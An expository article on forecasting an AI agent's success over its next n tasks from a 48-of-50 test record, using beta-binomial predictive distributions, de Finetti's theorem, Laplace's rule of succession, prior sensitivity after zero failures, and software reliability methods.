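# Forecasting how an AI system will do on its next n tasks from a finite set of test results

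## The forecasting problem and the basic model

Forecasting from test results means turning a record of passes and failures into probabilities for tasks that a system has not yet attempted. Engineers have done this for decades with software such as telephone switches, and researchers now apply the same methods to language models. For example, an AI agent (a language model that carries out tasks with tools such as a browser or a code editor) has passed 48 of 50 test tasks. Its operator is about to give it 20 more of the same kind and wants to know how well it is likely to do.

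A forecast for the next 20 tasks could predict whether the next task will pass, how many of the 20 will pass, whether all 20 will pass, or when the first failure will come. An operator who checks every result by hand mostly cares about how many pass, because that determines the amount of repair work. If the 20 tasks form a chain in which one failure spoils the batch, only the chance that all 20 pass matters. The last two predictions are closely related, since all 20 tasks pass exactly when the first failure comes after the twentieth.

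The test score of 96% is a reasonable first guess at the agent's chance of passing the next task, but it is much less useful for other forecasts, such as how many of the next 20 tasks the agent will pass. 96% of 20 is 19.2, which is not a possible count. Even if the agent had a chance of exactly 0.96 on every task, it would pass all 20 about 44% of the time, 19 of them 37% of the time, 18 of them 15% of the time, and fewer than 18 the remaining 4% of the time. It would therefore fail at least one task more often than not.

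And nobody knows that the chance is 0.96. Other values could easily have produced the same test record:

| Chance of passing each task | Chance of scoring exactly 48 of 50 | Chance of passing the next 20 | Average number of tasks up to and including the first failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 7.8% | 12% | 10 |
| 0.96 | 27.6% | 44% | 25 |
| 0.99 | 7.6% | 82% | 100 |

An agent with a 0.90 chance of success on each task and an agent with a 0.99 chance are almost equally likely to score 48 out of 50 on a test. Yet the first has about a one-in-eight chance of completing the next 20 tasks without a failure, and the second has a better than four-in-five chance. A usable forecast therefore has to account for the uncertainty about the agent's success rate that remains after the test.

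### The pass/fail model and its update

In the basic model, the system either passes or fails each task. The success probability θ is the unknown chance that the system passes a task drawn at random from a specified kind. Outcomes are independent given θ, so someone who knew θ would learn nothing about the outcome of the 51st task from the results of the first 50.

A single θ is enough even when some tasks are harder than others, because the tasks are picked at random. Suppose the agent is certain to pass 90% of the tasks of this kind and has a 60% chance of passing each of the rest. It then passes a randomly picked task with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.96, and it has the same chance on a second random pick whatever happened on the first.

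Since θ is unknown, the forecaster describes it with a probability distribution. The prior is that distribution before the test. The likelihood is the probability of the observed results for each possible value of θ. With s passes and f failures among N tests, in a given order, it is

θ^s × (1 − θ)^f.

The posterior is the forecaster's distribution over θ given the test results. By Bayes' rule, it is proportional to the prior times the likelihood.

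The usual choice of prior is a beta distribution, Beta(a, b), whose density is proportional to θ^(a−1) × (1 − θ)^(b−1). It has the same algebraic form as the likelihood, so multiplying the two only adds exponents:

θ^(a+s−1) × (1 − θ)^(b+f−1).

This is the density of Beta(a+s, b+f), up to a constant. Updating the prior only requires adding the s passes to a and the f failures to b, so the prior acts like a record of earlier tasks with total weight a + b.

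Beta(1, 1) is the flat prior, under which every value of θ between 0 and 1 is equally plausible before the test. After 48 passes and 2 failures, the posterior is Beta(49, 3), with a mean of 49/52, or 0.942, a little below the raw score. The central 95% credible interval, a range that contains θ with 95% posterior probability, runs from 0.865 to 0.988. About 10% of the probability lies below 0.90 and only 1.5% above 0.99. These shares differ even though 0.90 and 0.99 fit the record about equally well, because the flat prior gives equal weight to every value and the range below 0.90 is much wider than the range above 0.99. A forecaster who started instead from Beta(9, 1), perhaps because an earlier version of the agent did well, would end at Beta(57, 3), with a mean of 0.95.

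Thomas Bayes did this calculation for the flat prior in an essay published in 1763, after his death. An example in the essay shows how a larger test reduces uncertainty. If a man watches a lottery produce ten blanks and one prize, the probability that the true ratio of blanks to prizes lies between 9 to 1 and 11 to 1 is only about 7.7%. After 10,000 blanks and 1,000 prizes, the observed ratio is still 10 to 1, but the probability is about 97%.

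Recent work on language models uses the same approach. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) puts a separate beta prior on each prompt and updates it with results from repeated generations. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) also computes a posterior for each question, from a prior that can be uniform or include earlier evidence about the model. Both papers estimate a probability for repeated attempts at a single prompt or question, whereas θ here applies to a whole kind of task.

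### Exchangeability, or why one unknown θ is a fair description

The operator sees only passes and failures, not the success probability θ. The best explanation of where θ comes from starts with a judgement about the outcomes.

A sequence of outcomes is exchangeable if reordering the outcomes does not change its probability. There are 1,225 ways to place 2 failures among 50 tasks, and a forecaster who judges the tasks exchangeable gives each the same probability. If failures on tasks 49 and 50 would worry the operator more than failures on tasks 3 and 17, perhaps because someone changed the agent's instructions near the end, the operator does not regard the tasks as exchangeable and should not summarise the record by its totals.

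Exchangeability is a weaker assumption than independence. Fortini and Petrone (2024), in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, point out that full independence would rule out learning, because the probability of the next outcome would be the same after any record. The forecast after 48 passes in 50 would be the same as after 2 passes in 50. To learn from the record, the forecaster has to treat outcomes as dependent, since each is evidence about the others even if the tasks have no physical link.

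De Finetti's theorem, which the Italian actuary Bruno de Finetti published in 1931, connects this judgement to the model. If a forecaster regards a pass/fail sequence as exchangeable however long it runs, the forecaster's probabilities are exactly those of someone who believes that there is a fixed θ, that outcomes are independent given θ, and that θ has some probability distribution. The statistician David Spiegelhalter, in Scientific American's *Probability Probably Doesn’t Exist* (2024), finds it remarkable that a purely subjective starting point leads people to act as if objective chances drove events. Under the theorem, θ is the fraction of passes in the long run, and the prior, as *The Bayesian Way* (2025) puts it, encodes beliefs about that limiting frequency.

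All of this holds even if θ was never drawn at random. Fortini and Petrone illustrate this with an urn of white and coloured balls. The urn has a definite composition that the person drawing from it does not know, and the prior describes that person's information. An agent with fixed weights and fixed instructions is much like the urn.

The theorem guarantees that some prior exists but doesn't identify it, so the beta shape is a convenience that the forecaster has to justify separately. The theorem also requires a sequence that could go on forever. For example, a pool might contain just two tasks, one that the agent always passes and one that it always fails, given in random order. The outcomes are exchangeable, but a pass on the first task makes a failure on the second certain, and no distribution over a fixed θ reproduces that.

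This problem is smaller for larger pools. Diaconis and Freedman (1980) proved in *Finite Exchangeable Sequences* that, for pass/fail outcomes, the probabilities for k tasks out of an exchangeable sequence of M differ by at most 4k/M from those of some fixed-θ model with a prior. With 50 test tasks and 20 future ones, k is 70, so a pool of 28,000 tasks keeps the error within one percentage point. For a pool of 200, the bound exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing, so the forecaster would do better to directly model the draws without replacement.

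### Reliability as a run without failures

Software engineers normally define reliability as the probability that software operates without failure for a stated period in a stated environment. In the opening chapter of the *Handbook of Software Reliability Engineering*, Lyu writes that failure, time and operational environment need spelling out in this definition, and each has a counterpart for the agent.

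In Lyu's account, a failure occurs when the user perceives that the program has stopped delivering the expected service. In a test of an AI agent, the scoring rule has to determine what counts as a failure.

Time can be measured in units other than hours. Lyu allows transactions or test cases, and Williams (2014), in *An Introduction to Software Reliability Engineering*, uses the term "natural units" for units such as telephone calls, queries and jobs. Software that never stops also fits this scheme, because engineers can divide its operation into separate runs, as Musa and Ackerman (1989) do in *Quantifying Software Validation*. For the agent, the period is n tasks.

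The model represents the environment by an operational profile, the probability distribution of the tasks that a system receives in use. If nine tenths of an agent's work is answering billing questions and one tenth is issuing refunds, those proportions are part of its profile. The same software can have very different reliability under different profiles, so a reliability figure is incomplete without a profile.

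*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) defines a language model's reliability as the probability that it succeeds on every one of the next n tasks drawn from a stated operational profile. This probability is θ^n if θ is known; otherwise, the forecaster averages θ^n over the posterior to get the all-pass probability. In the 48-of-50 case with a flat prior, the all-pass probability for the next 20 tasks is about 36%, compared with 44% if the forecaster treats 0.96 as the true value of θ.

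They criticize earlier statistical work on language-model evaluation for considering only the chance of failing a single task, which is the case n = 1. Accuracy is narrower still, since it is the proportion of correct answers on one fixed dataset. They also distinguish reliability from safety. A system that fails often but harmlessly is unreliable but may be safe, while a system that almost never fails can be unsafe if its rare failures are catastrophic. An all-pass probability treats every failure alike unless the scoring rule distinguishes the serious ones.

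### What the forecast assumes

The arithmetic above is exact, but it describes the agent only as well as the assumptions do. A false assumption does not always invalidate a conclusion. Spiegelhalter's article gives the example of a British trial of the steroid dexamethasone in more than 6,000 people in hospital with COVID-19. The standard analysis treated patients as independent and equally at risk. They were not, but the effect was strong enough that this hardly mattered. A forecast that every task will pass is more sensitive to such errors. If θ is 0.93 instead of 0.96, the expected number of passes in 20 tasks drops only from 19.2 to 18.6, but the chance that all 20 pass drops from 44% to 23%.

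The forecast rests on four assumptions:

1. The system stays fixed. The tested agent and the deployed agent must have the same model, instructions and tools. Lyu notes that software does not wear out, but that its reliability can fall after a faulty modification. An improvement breaks the assumption as well, though more pleasantly.

2. The scoring rule stays fixed. Traditional software has a specification to fail against, and language models mostly do not. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues therefore define reliability relative to a stated definition of failure and a stated scoring process, and they acknowledge that the scoring may itself be noisy. If an automatic checker graded the 50 tests and customers judge the next 20, the two sets of results do not share a θ.

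3. Outcomes are independent given θ. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues defend this for tasks that each start in a fresh session, and they count a whole series of related prompts with one goal as a single task. They also say plainly that agents whose tasks depend on one another through memory or tool use violate it. That is a serious restriction for the agent in the example, which may well keep notes or leave changed files behind from one task to the next.

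4. Future tasks come from the same distribution as the test tasks. Musa and Ackerman state the favourable case: if testers select cases strictly at random from the operational profile, the failure rate at the end of testing should match the rate in the field, provided nobody changes the software afterwards. Testers often have good reasons to do something else. In one project that Musa and Ackerman describe, the testers limited repetition so as to find faults faster, and the expected failure rate in operation was half the rate in the test. Benchmark designers who pick unusually hard tasks push the forecast in the same direction, and those who pick clean, well-specified ones probably push it the other way.

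## From test counts to a forecast for the next n tasks

If the four assumptions hold, the posterior for θ contains everything the test revealed about the agent, and the forecaster can use it to calculate probabilities for the next n tasks. If θ were known, the number of passes in n independent tasks, each with chance of success θ, would follow a binomial distribution. Since θ is uncertain, the forecaster averages the binomial probabilities over all possible values of θ, weighted by the posterior. This average has a short exact formula when the posterior is a beta distribution.

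### Averaging the binomial over the posterior

Let u = a + s be the total of prior and observed passes, and v = b + f the same total for failures. In the running example, the agent has passed 48 of 50 tasks, the prior is flat and 20 tasks are to come, so u = 49, v = 3 and n = 20.

For a given θ, the probability of exactly k passes in n tasks is

C(n, k) × θ^k × (1 − θ)^(n−k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k tasks pass. The posterior density of θ is

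θ^(u−1) × (1 − θ)^(v−1) / B(u, v).

Here B is the beta function, the constant that makes the density integrate to 1. For whole numbers, B(u, v) = (u−1)! × (v−1)! / (u+v−1)!. Multiplying the two expressions adds the exponents, and what remains under the integral is another beta density without its constant. That constant is B(u+k, v+n−k), so

P(k passes) = C(n, k) × B(u + k, v + n − k) / B(u, v).

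This is the beta-binomial distribution. *Posterior Predictive for Bernoulli Trials with Beta Prior* (Lopes, 2026) also derives it a second way, by computing the probability, before any testing, of seeing both the test result and the future result, then dividing by the probability of the test result alone.

The second route is older. Laplace used it in *Mémoire sur les probabilités* (1781) to calculate how likely a particular split of boys and girls is among future births, from the known number of each so far. He started from a flat prior, so his answer is the formula above with a = b = 1. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) uses the same prior and formula to forecast how many members of a subgroup will have a given outcome in a new sample.

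The expected number of passes is n × u/(u+v), which for the agent is 20 × 49/52 = 18.85. The variance is

n × u/(u+v) × v/(u+v) × (u+v+n)/(u+v+1).

Everything before the last factor is the ordinary binomial variance with θ equal to the posterior mean. The last factor increases the variance to account for uncertainty about θ. Here it is 72/53, or 1.36, which raises the standard deviation from 1.04 passes to 1.22.

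Self and Cheeseman (2013), in *Bayesian Prediction for Artificial Intelligence*, explain the extra variance by splitting the total into a part due to luck, which would remain even if the forecaster knew θ, and a part due to uncertainty about θ. For the agent, these are 1.07 and 0.41. The second part is always n/(u+v) times the first, here 20/52, so its relative size depends on how long the run is compared with the test. Self and Cheeseman point out that even a million observations do not make a single estimate of θ safe for forecasting the next several million.

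The formula also applies to a small pool of tasks tested without replacement, a case the fixed-θ model seemed to leave out. In *Bernoulli Trials With Skewed Propensities for Certification and Validation*, Singpurwalla and Lai (2020) start from the total number of passes in the whole pool instead of from θ. If every total is equally likely beforehand and the test contains no failures, their probability that every remaining task passes is exactly the flat-prior beta-binomial answer. The two approaches also agree when the test contains failures, because a flat prior on θ makes every total from 0 to M equally likely for a pool of M tasks. Both starting points therefore assign the same probability to every sequence of outcomes. An operator with a pool of 200 tasks who considers every total equally likely beforehand can use the formula unchanged.

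### The chance that every task passes

Setting k = n gives the all-pass probability:

B(a+s+n, b+f) / B(a+s, b+f), or B(u+n, v) / B(u, v).

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues derive the same ratio as the posterior mean of a language model's reliability over n tasks. Most of the factorials cancel, which leaves a product of n fractions:

u/(u+v) × (u+1)/(u+v+1) × … × (u+n−1)/(u+v+n−1).

Each fraction is the chance that the next task passes, given that every earlier task in the run has passed. The forecaster starts at u/(u+v), imagines a pass, adds 1 to u, and repeats. For the agent the first fraction is 49/52, or 0.942, and the twentieth is 68/71, or 0.958. The whole product reduces to

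(49 × 50 × 51) / (69 × 70 × 71) = 0.364.

For a single task, the formula reduces to the posterior mean, (a+s)/(a+b+N). With a flat prior this becomes (s+1)/(N+2), which is Laplace's rule of succession. Laplace published his first major work on this kind of inference in 1774, and Stigler (1986), in *Laplace's 1774 Memoir on Inverse Probability*, considers it arguably the most influential article in mathematical statistics before 1800. Laplace's best-known use of the rule was to calculate the odds that the sun would rise tomorrow, given 5,000 years of sunrises. He immediately added that someone who understands what makes the sun rise each day would be far more confident. The rule uses only the counts and a flat prior, so an operator who knows more should include that knowledge in the prior.

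A whole distribution over θ can be reduced to one probability for a single event. *Uncertainty about Probability* (Howard, 1988) discusses this reduction, using the failure of nuclear power plants as its example. It describes the unknown chance as a number that a person would adopt as the probability on learning it. Consistency then requires that, with no further information, the person's probability for the event be the mean of their distribution over that number. The mean is 0.942 for success on one task, where the number is θ, and 0.364 for a perfect run of 20, where it is θ^20.

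### The wait for the first failure

Let T be the position of the first failure, so that T − 1 tasks pass before it. T is greater than t exactly when the first t tasks all pass, so

P(T > t) = B(u+t, v) / B(u, v).

The chance that the first failure comes on task 1 is v/(u+v). After that, Fader and Hardie (2007), in *How to Project Customer Retention*, give a recursion that avoids beta functions altogether. In the notation used here it is

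P(T = t) = P(T = t−1) × (u+t−2) / (u+v+t−1).

The agent has a 5.8% chance of failing its first task and a 25% chance of failing at least once in the first five. By the thirteenth task, the chance that it has failed at least once is just over half. The mean of T is (u+v−1)/(v−1), or 25.5 tasks. If θ were exactly 0.96, the mean would be almost the same, 25 tasks, but the chance of at least one failure would not pass one half until the seventeenth task. Uncertainty about θ makes both an early failure and a very long wait more likely, and the long waits keep the mean high. When v is 1 or less, as after a test without failures under a flat prior, the mean is infinite, so the median is the more useful summary.

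Fader and Hardie used this distribution to forecast how long subscribers stay with a firm. In their model, each customer has a fixed chance of cancelling at each renewal, and the chance varies between customers according to a beta distribution. They fitted the model to seven years of records for one group of customers, and its forecast of the share still subscribed after twelve years was 4% too high. A straight line fitted to the same data was 81% too low, an exponential curve 30% too low and a quadratic 92% too high.

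The renewal rate in their data rises with time, and it rises in the model even though no individual customer becomes more loyal. Customers who were always likely to cancel leave early, so those who remain are more loyal on average. The agent's forecast pass rate climbs from 0.942 to 0.958 along a perfect run for a similar reason. Each pass makes low values of θ less plausible, though the agent itself does not improve. The comparison is limited because the customers differ from one another, while the agent has a single θ that the forecaster does not know.

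### Why a single estimate of θ misleads

A plug-in forecast skips the averaging and uses one estimate of θ as if it were the true value. For the agent there are two natural estimates, the raw score of 0.96 and the posterior mean of 49/52:

| Passes in the next 20 | Averaged over the posterior | Plug-in, θ = 0.96 | Plug-in, θ = 49/52 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 36.4% | 44.2% | 30.5% |
| 19 | 32.1% | 36.8% | 37.3% |
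| 18 | 18.2% | 14.6% | 21.7% |
| 17 | 8.3% | 3.6% | 8.0% |
| 16 | 3.3% | 0.6% | 2.1% |
| 15 or fewer | 1.6% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Expected passes | 18.85 | 19.20 | 18.85 |
| Highest count that the agent reaches with at least 95% probability | 17 | 18 | 17 |

The expected counts hardly differ, so an operator who only wanted a rough idea of the number of repairs could use any column. But the chance of a bad run differs a lot. The probability of four or more failures is 4.9% after averaging and only 0.7% with the raw score plugged in. An operator who relied on the raw score would promise at least 18 passes with 95% confidence, but the probability of that result under the averaged forecast is only 87%.

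Self and Cheeseman found an error of the same kind in a textbook exercise. A manufacturer of cotter pins "knows from experience" that 6% of the pins are defective, sells them in boxes of 100 and guarantees at most 10 defective pins per box. The textbook answer treats 6% as exact, which implies that 3.76% of boxes will break the guarantee. If the experience consists of 6 defects in 100 pins, the beta-binomial answer is 9.92%. That figure falls to 4.53% if the 6% estimate is based on 1,000 pins, and to 3.84% if it is based on 10,000. Self and Cheeseman wrote with expert systems in mind, and they observed that a statistician would know not to treat the estimate as exact after a small sample, while an automated system has nobody to make that judgment.

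Plugging in the posterior mean gives the right expected count but puts the probability of a perfect run at 0.305, below the 0.364 obtained by averaging over the posterior. Averaging gives the higher number because θ^20 is convex (its graph curves upward). Suppose an agent's θ is equally likely to be 0.90 or 1. The mean is 0.95, and 0.95^20 is about 36%. But the chance of a perfect run is 12% if θ is 0.90 and 100% if θ is 1, so the correct forecast is the average of the two, 56%. Jensen's inequality states that the average of a convex function is never less than the function of the average. For n of 2 or more, the all-pass probability therefore exceeds the posterior mean raised to the power n unless the forecaster is certain of θ.

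Laplace's memoir describes the same effect in a problem about two players of unequal skill. Nobody knows which is stronger, so each has a one-half chance of winning the first game. If the stronger player wins each game 60% of the time, player A wins the first five games with probability 4.4%, the average of 0.6^5 and 0.4^5. Modeling the games as fair coin flips would give 1/32, or 3.1%. Laplace warned that treating an even chance that comes from ignorance like the even chance of a fair coin could lead to considerable errors.

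Jensen's inequality implies that the averaged forecast is higher than one computed from the posterior mean, but not necessarily higher than one computed from the raw score. With a flat prior, the posterior mean is 0.942, below the raw score of 0.96, which lowers the chance of a perfect run from 0.442 to 0.305. Averaging over the posterior raises it to 0.364, still below 0.442. With Self and Cheeseman's prior, which sets a and b to zero, the posterior mean equals the raw score, and the chance of a perfect run is 0.501, above 0.442 as the inequality requires. Even with the flat prior, the averaged forecast is higher than the raw-score forecast for runs of 54 or more tasks, because it falls more slowly as n grows.

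### Uncertainty about θ^n and uncertainty about the run

An operator told that the chance of a perfect run is 0.364 may reasonably ask for an error bar. The answer depends on what the operator is unsure about, and two different distributions are easy to mix up.

Since θ is uncertain, θ^20 has a posterior distribution of its own. It rises whenever θ rises, so its quantiles are the quantiles of θ raised to the twentieth power. The 95% credible interval for θ, 0.865 to 0.988, therefore becomes 0.056 to 0.78 for θ^20. The median is 0.343. The mean is

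E[θ^n] = B(u+n, v) / B(u, v),

which is by definition the all-pass probability, 0.364 for the agent.

The forecast of 0.364 already includes the uncertainty about θ, so the very wide interval is no reason to distrust it when making a decision today. An operator who replaced it with 0.056 to be cautious would count that uncertainty twice.

The interval shows how far further testing could move the forecast. An unlimited test would reveal θ, and the forecast would become θ^20. A limited test would usually move it less. If the agent took 50 more tasks and passed them all, the all-pass probability for the following 20 would rise to 0.58. With two failures it would be 0.40, and with five it would drop to 0.22. Before the extra test, the average of the possible new forecasts, weighted by how likely each is, must equal the present 0.364, so an operator who expects more testing to raise the forecast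 should already have a higher forecast.

The predictive distribution of the count describes what may happen in the run itself. It includes luck as well as uncertainty about θ, so it would remain spread out even if the operator knew θ exactly. The agent has a 95.1% probability of passing at least 17 of the 20 tasks. Because passes come in whole numbers, a prediction interval can rarely have a probability of exactly 95%. The central interval, which leaves at most 2.5% on either side, runs from 16 to 20 and has a probability of 98.4%.

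A common mistake is to multiply the 95% credible interval for θ by 20 and present the result as a 95% range for the number of passes. For the agent this gives 17.3 to 19.8, which includes only 18 and 19 passes. Those two results have a combined probability of about 50%, and the range leaves out 20 passes, the most likely result.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues incorrectly give the distribution of reliability over n tasks as the posterior density of θ multiplied by θ^n. This product integrates to the probability of passing all n tasks instead of to 1, so it yields the correct mean but no quantiles. The correct density of r = θ^n is the posterior density of θ at r^(1/n), multiplied by r^(1/n − 1)/n. This density isn't needed in practice, because it is easier to raise the quantiles of θ to the power n.

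Some published ranges measure neither kind of uncertainty. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), a study of systems built from several language models, updates a beta prior with test failures and reports how the posterior mean varies across a set of priors. It warns that this range is not a credible interval and leaves out sampling uncertainty. With a large enough test, such a range could be narrow even though the result of the next n tasks was still uncertain.

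Singpurwalla and Lai note that a bet on a number of successes can be settled, but a bet on an unobservable chance never can. Nobody will ever observe θ^20, but after the run the operator will know whether the agent passed 17 tasks or 20, and over many runs can check how accurate the stated probabilities were.

The choice between the two distributions depends on the decision:

| Decision | What to use | In the 48-of-50 case |
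|---|---|---|
| How many repairs to plan for | Predictive distribution of the count | 1.15 failures expected; 4.9% chance of four or more |
| Whether to start a run that one failure would spoil | All-pass probability | 0.364 |
| Where to place the first manual check | Distribution of the first failure | 25% chance of a failure in the first five tasks |
| Whether to test more before deciding | Posterior of θ^20 | 95% interval from 0.056 to 0.78 |

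Suppose a perfect batch of 20 earns the operator $150 and a spoiled one costs $100. The batch is worth starting if the chance of a perfect run exceeds 0.40. The raw-score forecast of 0.442 implies that the operator should start the batch, with an apparent expected gain of about $10. The averaged forecast of 0.364 implies an expected loss of about $9, so the better choice is to decline.

The operator can then use the posterior of θ^20 to decide how much to spend on further tests. There is about a 40% chance that θ^20 is above the break-even point, in which case an operator who knew θ would accept the batch after all. Averaging the profit over those cases, and counting zero for the rest, gives about $16. For this one batch, the operator should not pay more than that for further tests, however thorough they are. The same information is worth much more if many similar batches are waiting.

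Many criteria fall between counting repairs and requiring every task to pass. Medical researchers use such a criterion when they estimate, midway through a trial, whether it will succeed. For a trial with a yes-or-no result for each patient, *An introduction to the determination of the probability of a successful trial* (2021) lists every possible number of responses among the remaining patients and adds up the beta-binomial probabilities of those that would make the whole trial a success. The agent's operator can do the same. If a contract requires a pass rate of at least 95% over all 70 tasks, including the 50 already done, the agent needs 67 passes in total and so 19 more. The probability that it passes all 20 remaining tasks is 0.364 and the probability that it passes exactly 19 is 0.321, so its chance of meeting the contract is about 69%.

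### Computing the forecast

For exact results, it is convenient to count failures and start from the perfect run:

1. Set u = a + s and v = b + f.
2. Multiply the n fractions (u+i)/(u+v+i), for i from 0 to n − 1. The product is P(0 failures), the all-pass probability.
3. Find each further probability from the one before it: P(j failures) = P(j−1 failures) × (n−j+1)/j × (v+j−1)/(u+n−j).
4. Compute the expected number of passes as n × u/(u+v). For a lower limit on the count, add the probabilities from zero failures upwards until the sum reaches the level required, say 95%, and subtract the last j from n.
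5. For a central 95% prediction interval, take as the lower end the smallest count at which the cumulative probability, added from zero passes upwards, reaches 2.5%. The upper end is the smallest count at which it reaches 97.5%.
6. For a credible interval on θ^n, look up the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of Beta(u, v) and raise both to the power n.

For the agent, step 2 gives a probability of 0.364 for no failures. Step 3 multiplies this by 20 × 3/68 to get 0.321 for one failure, then by 19/2 × 4/67 to get 0.182 for two, then by 18/3 × 5/66 to get 0.083 for three. The running total is then 0.951, so the lower limit is 20 − 3 = 17. In a very long run, the probability of no failures may be too small for a computer to store. Adding logarithms instead of multiplying avoids this.

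SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, includes the distribution as betabinom, which takes n, u and v in that order. The order is worth checking when a formula comes from another source, because Fader and Hardie attach their first parameter to cancellations and *More Agents, More Reliable?* attaches its first to failures. Swapping u and v would produce a forecast that a good agent will fail nearly every task.

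Simulation takes a few more lines of code but carries over to models that have no exact formula:

1. Draw one value of θ from Beta(u, v).
2. Record θ^n.
3. Draw a number of passes from the binomial distribution with n tasks and that θ, and record it.
4. Repeat, say, 100,000 times.

The recorded values of θ^n approximate the posterior of θ^n, and the recorded counts approximate the predictive distribution. The forecaster can read means and quantiles from each list. The average of θ^n and the share of runs with n passes both estimate the probability of passing all n tasks, but the average is less noisy. With 100,000 draws, the average has a standard error of about 0.0006 for the agent, compared with 0.0015 for the share.

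Each run must draw θ once and keep it for all n tasks. If the program draws a fresh θ for every task, the tasks become independent, each with the mean chance of 49/52, and the result is the plug-in answer of 0.305. A small example from Lopes can help check the rest of the code. After 3 passes in 10 tasks with a Beta(1.5, 1.5) prior, the probabilities of 0 to 5 passes in the next five tasks should be 0.164, 0.295, 0.283, 0.175, 0.069 and 0.014.

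## The choice of prior and forecasts after few or no failures

Suppose that the agent had passed all 50 of its test tasks instead of 48. Its raw score would be 100%, and a plug-in forecast based on that score would promise that it never fails. The averaged forecast is more careful. With a flat prior and no failures, the product of fractions from the all-pass formula cancels almost completely:

(N+1)/(N+2) × (N+2)/(N+3) × … × (N+n)/(N+n+1) = (N+1)/(N+n+1).

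The agent would then pass all of its next 20 tasks with probability 51/71, or 0.718, and all of its next 50 with probability 51/101, or 0.505. An agent that passes every task in a test of any length has about even odds of passing the same number again without a failure.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, derived the same result for software that runs continuously. If a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, and the observer started with no opinion about its failure rate, the probability that it survives another t hours is t₀/(t₀ + t). They were writing about systems such as flight controls, which were usually required to have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. This observer would need to see a billion hours without failure before giving even odds that the program will survive a billion more.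 A single copy would take more than 100,000 years to run that long.

### What the prior contributes

The 50:50 result comes from the flat prior, and other priors give other odds. To see how much, write q for the failure probability, 1 − θ. After N clean tests the posterior density of q is proportional to

q^(b−1) × (1 − q)^(a+N−1).

If N is large, only small values of q remain plausible. For those, (1 − q)^(a+N−1) is close to e^(−Nq), and the chance of passing n more tasks, (1 − q)^n, is close to e^(−nq). The all-pass probability is therefore roughly

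∫ q^(b−1) e^(−(N+n)q) dq / ∫ q^(b−1) e^(−Nq) dq.

An integral of this form, with c in the exponent, equals a constant divided by c^b. The constants cancel, leaving

(N/(N+n))^b.

When n = N this is (1/2)^b, which depends only on b and not on the size of the test. The flat prior has b = 1 and gives 0.50. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), gives 0.71. The statistician Harold Jeffreys designed it so that a forecaster gets the same answer working with θ as with, say, the odds θ/(1 − θ), and many textbooks recommend it as a neutral choice. Both priors are meant to express ignorance, but their forecasts for a run as long as the test differ by the same amount however long a test the system passes without failure.

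The exact figures after 50 clean tasks are:

| Prior | Next 20 all pass | Next 50 all pass |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1), flat | 0.718 | 0.505 |
| Beta(½, ½), Jeffreys | 0.846 | 0.708 |
| Beta(9, 1) | 0.747 | 0.541 |
| Beta(1, 2) | 0.519 | 0.257 |
| Beta(1, 0.1) | 0.967 | 0.934 |

The forecast is much more sensitive to b than to a. Raising a from 1 to 9 is like adding eight passes to the 50 real ones, which changes the forecast little. Raising b from 1 to 2 is like adding a failure to a record that has none. Rahrouh (2005), in *Bayesian Zero-Failure Reliability Demonstration*, explains that the real passes have to outweigh these imaginary failures before they can demonstrate reliability.

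Making both parameters as small as possible is meant to let the data determine the forecast, but it fails when the test produces no failures. Self and Cheeseman's prior, which sets a and b to zero, gave a usable forecast for the agent with two failures. With no failures it gives none, because the posterior density of q is then proportional to 1/q near zero and has an infinite integral. As b shrinks towards zero, the forecast probability of success rises to 1. Littlewood and Strigini found the argument for tiny parameters fairly convincing when a test produces a reasonable amount of data, but noted that it breaks down when there are no failures, which is the case that matters for very reliable systems.

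Rahrouh recommends b = 1 and a = 0 when the purpose is to demonstrate reliability to someone else. This prior includes one imaginary failure, which keeps the posterior usable, and no imaginary passes. Applying it separately to each kind of task, however, can greatly increase the number of tests required. An operator who wants 95% confidence that the next 100 tasks will all succeed, and treats them as one kind, needs 1,900 tests without a failure. If the operator divides the tasks into two equal kinds, each with its own θ and its own prior with b = 1, the requirement rises to 3,850. With four kinds it is 7,749. The requirement rises because each added kind adds another imaginary failure, even though the system hasn't changed. Dividing a single imaginary failure among the four kinds, with b = ¼ for each, reduces the total to 1,902.

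A forecaster may also have real prior knowledge, and Littlewood and Strigini worked out how much of it a demanding claim would require. They supposed that a system must have an even chance of running a million hours without failure but is tested for only a thousand. Under one prior that meets this requirement after a test with no failures, the probability of surviving a million hours was already 0.458 before the test. Under another it was 0.499. With either prior, the observer must give the system nearly the required chance before testing begins, and the thousand hours raise it very little.

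Such a belief could come from experience with earlier products. Littlewood and Wright (1996), in *Reliability Prediction of a Software Product Using Testing Data from other Products*, modelled a family of similar products whose failure probabilities differ but come from a common, unknown distribution. An assessor has to allow for uncertainty about how reliable the earlier products were and how similar the new one is to them. In their numerical examples, even a perfect record for the earlier products raised confidence in the new one only modestly.

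Without this model, the agent's operator could mistakenly count the previous version's results as if they came from the new one. If the previous version had passed 500 tasks without failure, adding them all to the flat prior would give Beta(501, 1), and the forecast for the next 20 tasks would jump from 0.718 to 0.965. That would be right only if the two versions had the same θ, which 50 tests of the new version can hardly establish.

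### How many clean tests a forecast needs

An operator who is planning a test can turn the formula round. To reach an all-pass probability of p for n tasks under a flat prior, the number of clean tests must be at least

N = n × p/(1 − p) − 1.

Each future task therefore needs about 19 clean tests for a 95% forecast and about 99 for a 99% forecast. For other priors, the approximation gives N ≈ n × p^(1/b)/(1 − p^(1/b)), which is close to b × n × p/(1 − p) when p is near 1. Halving b roughly halves the work. For a run of 20 tasks the exact requirements are:

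| Prior | For a 50% forecast | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(½, ½), Jeffreys | 7 | 185 | 985 |
| Beta(1, 1), flat | 19 | 379 | 1,979 |
| Beta(1, 2) | 47 | 769 | 3,969 |

The 50 clean tests in the example are far too few to support 95% under any of these priors. An operator who finds 379 tests too many could reach 95% with many fewer by choosing a small enough b, but the confidence would then come from the choice of b.

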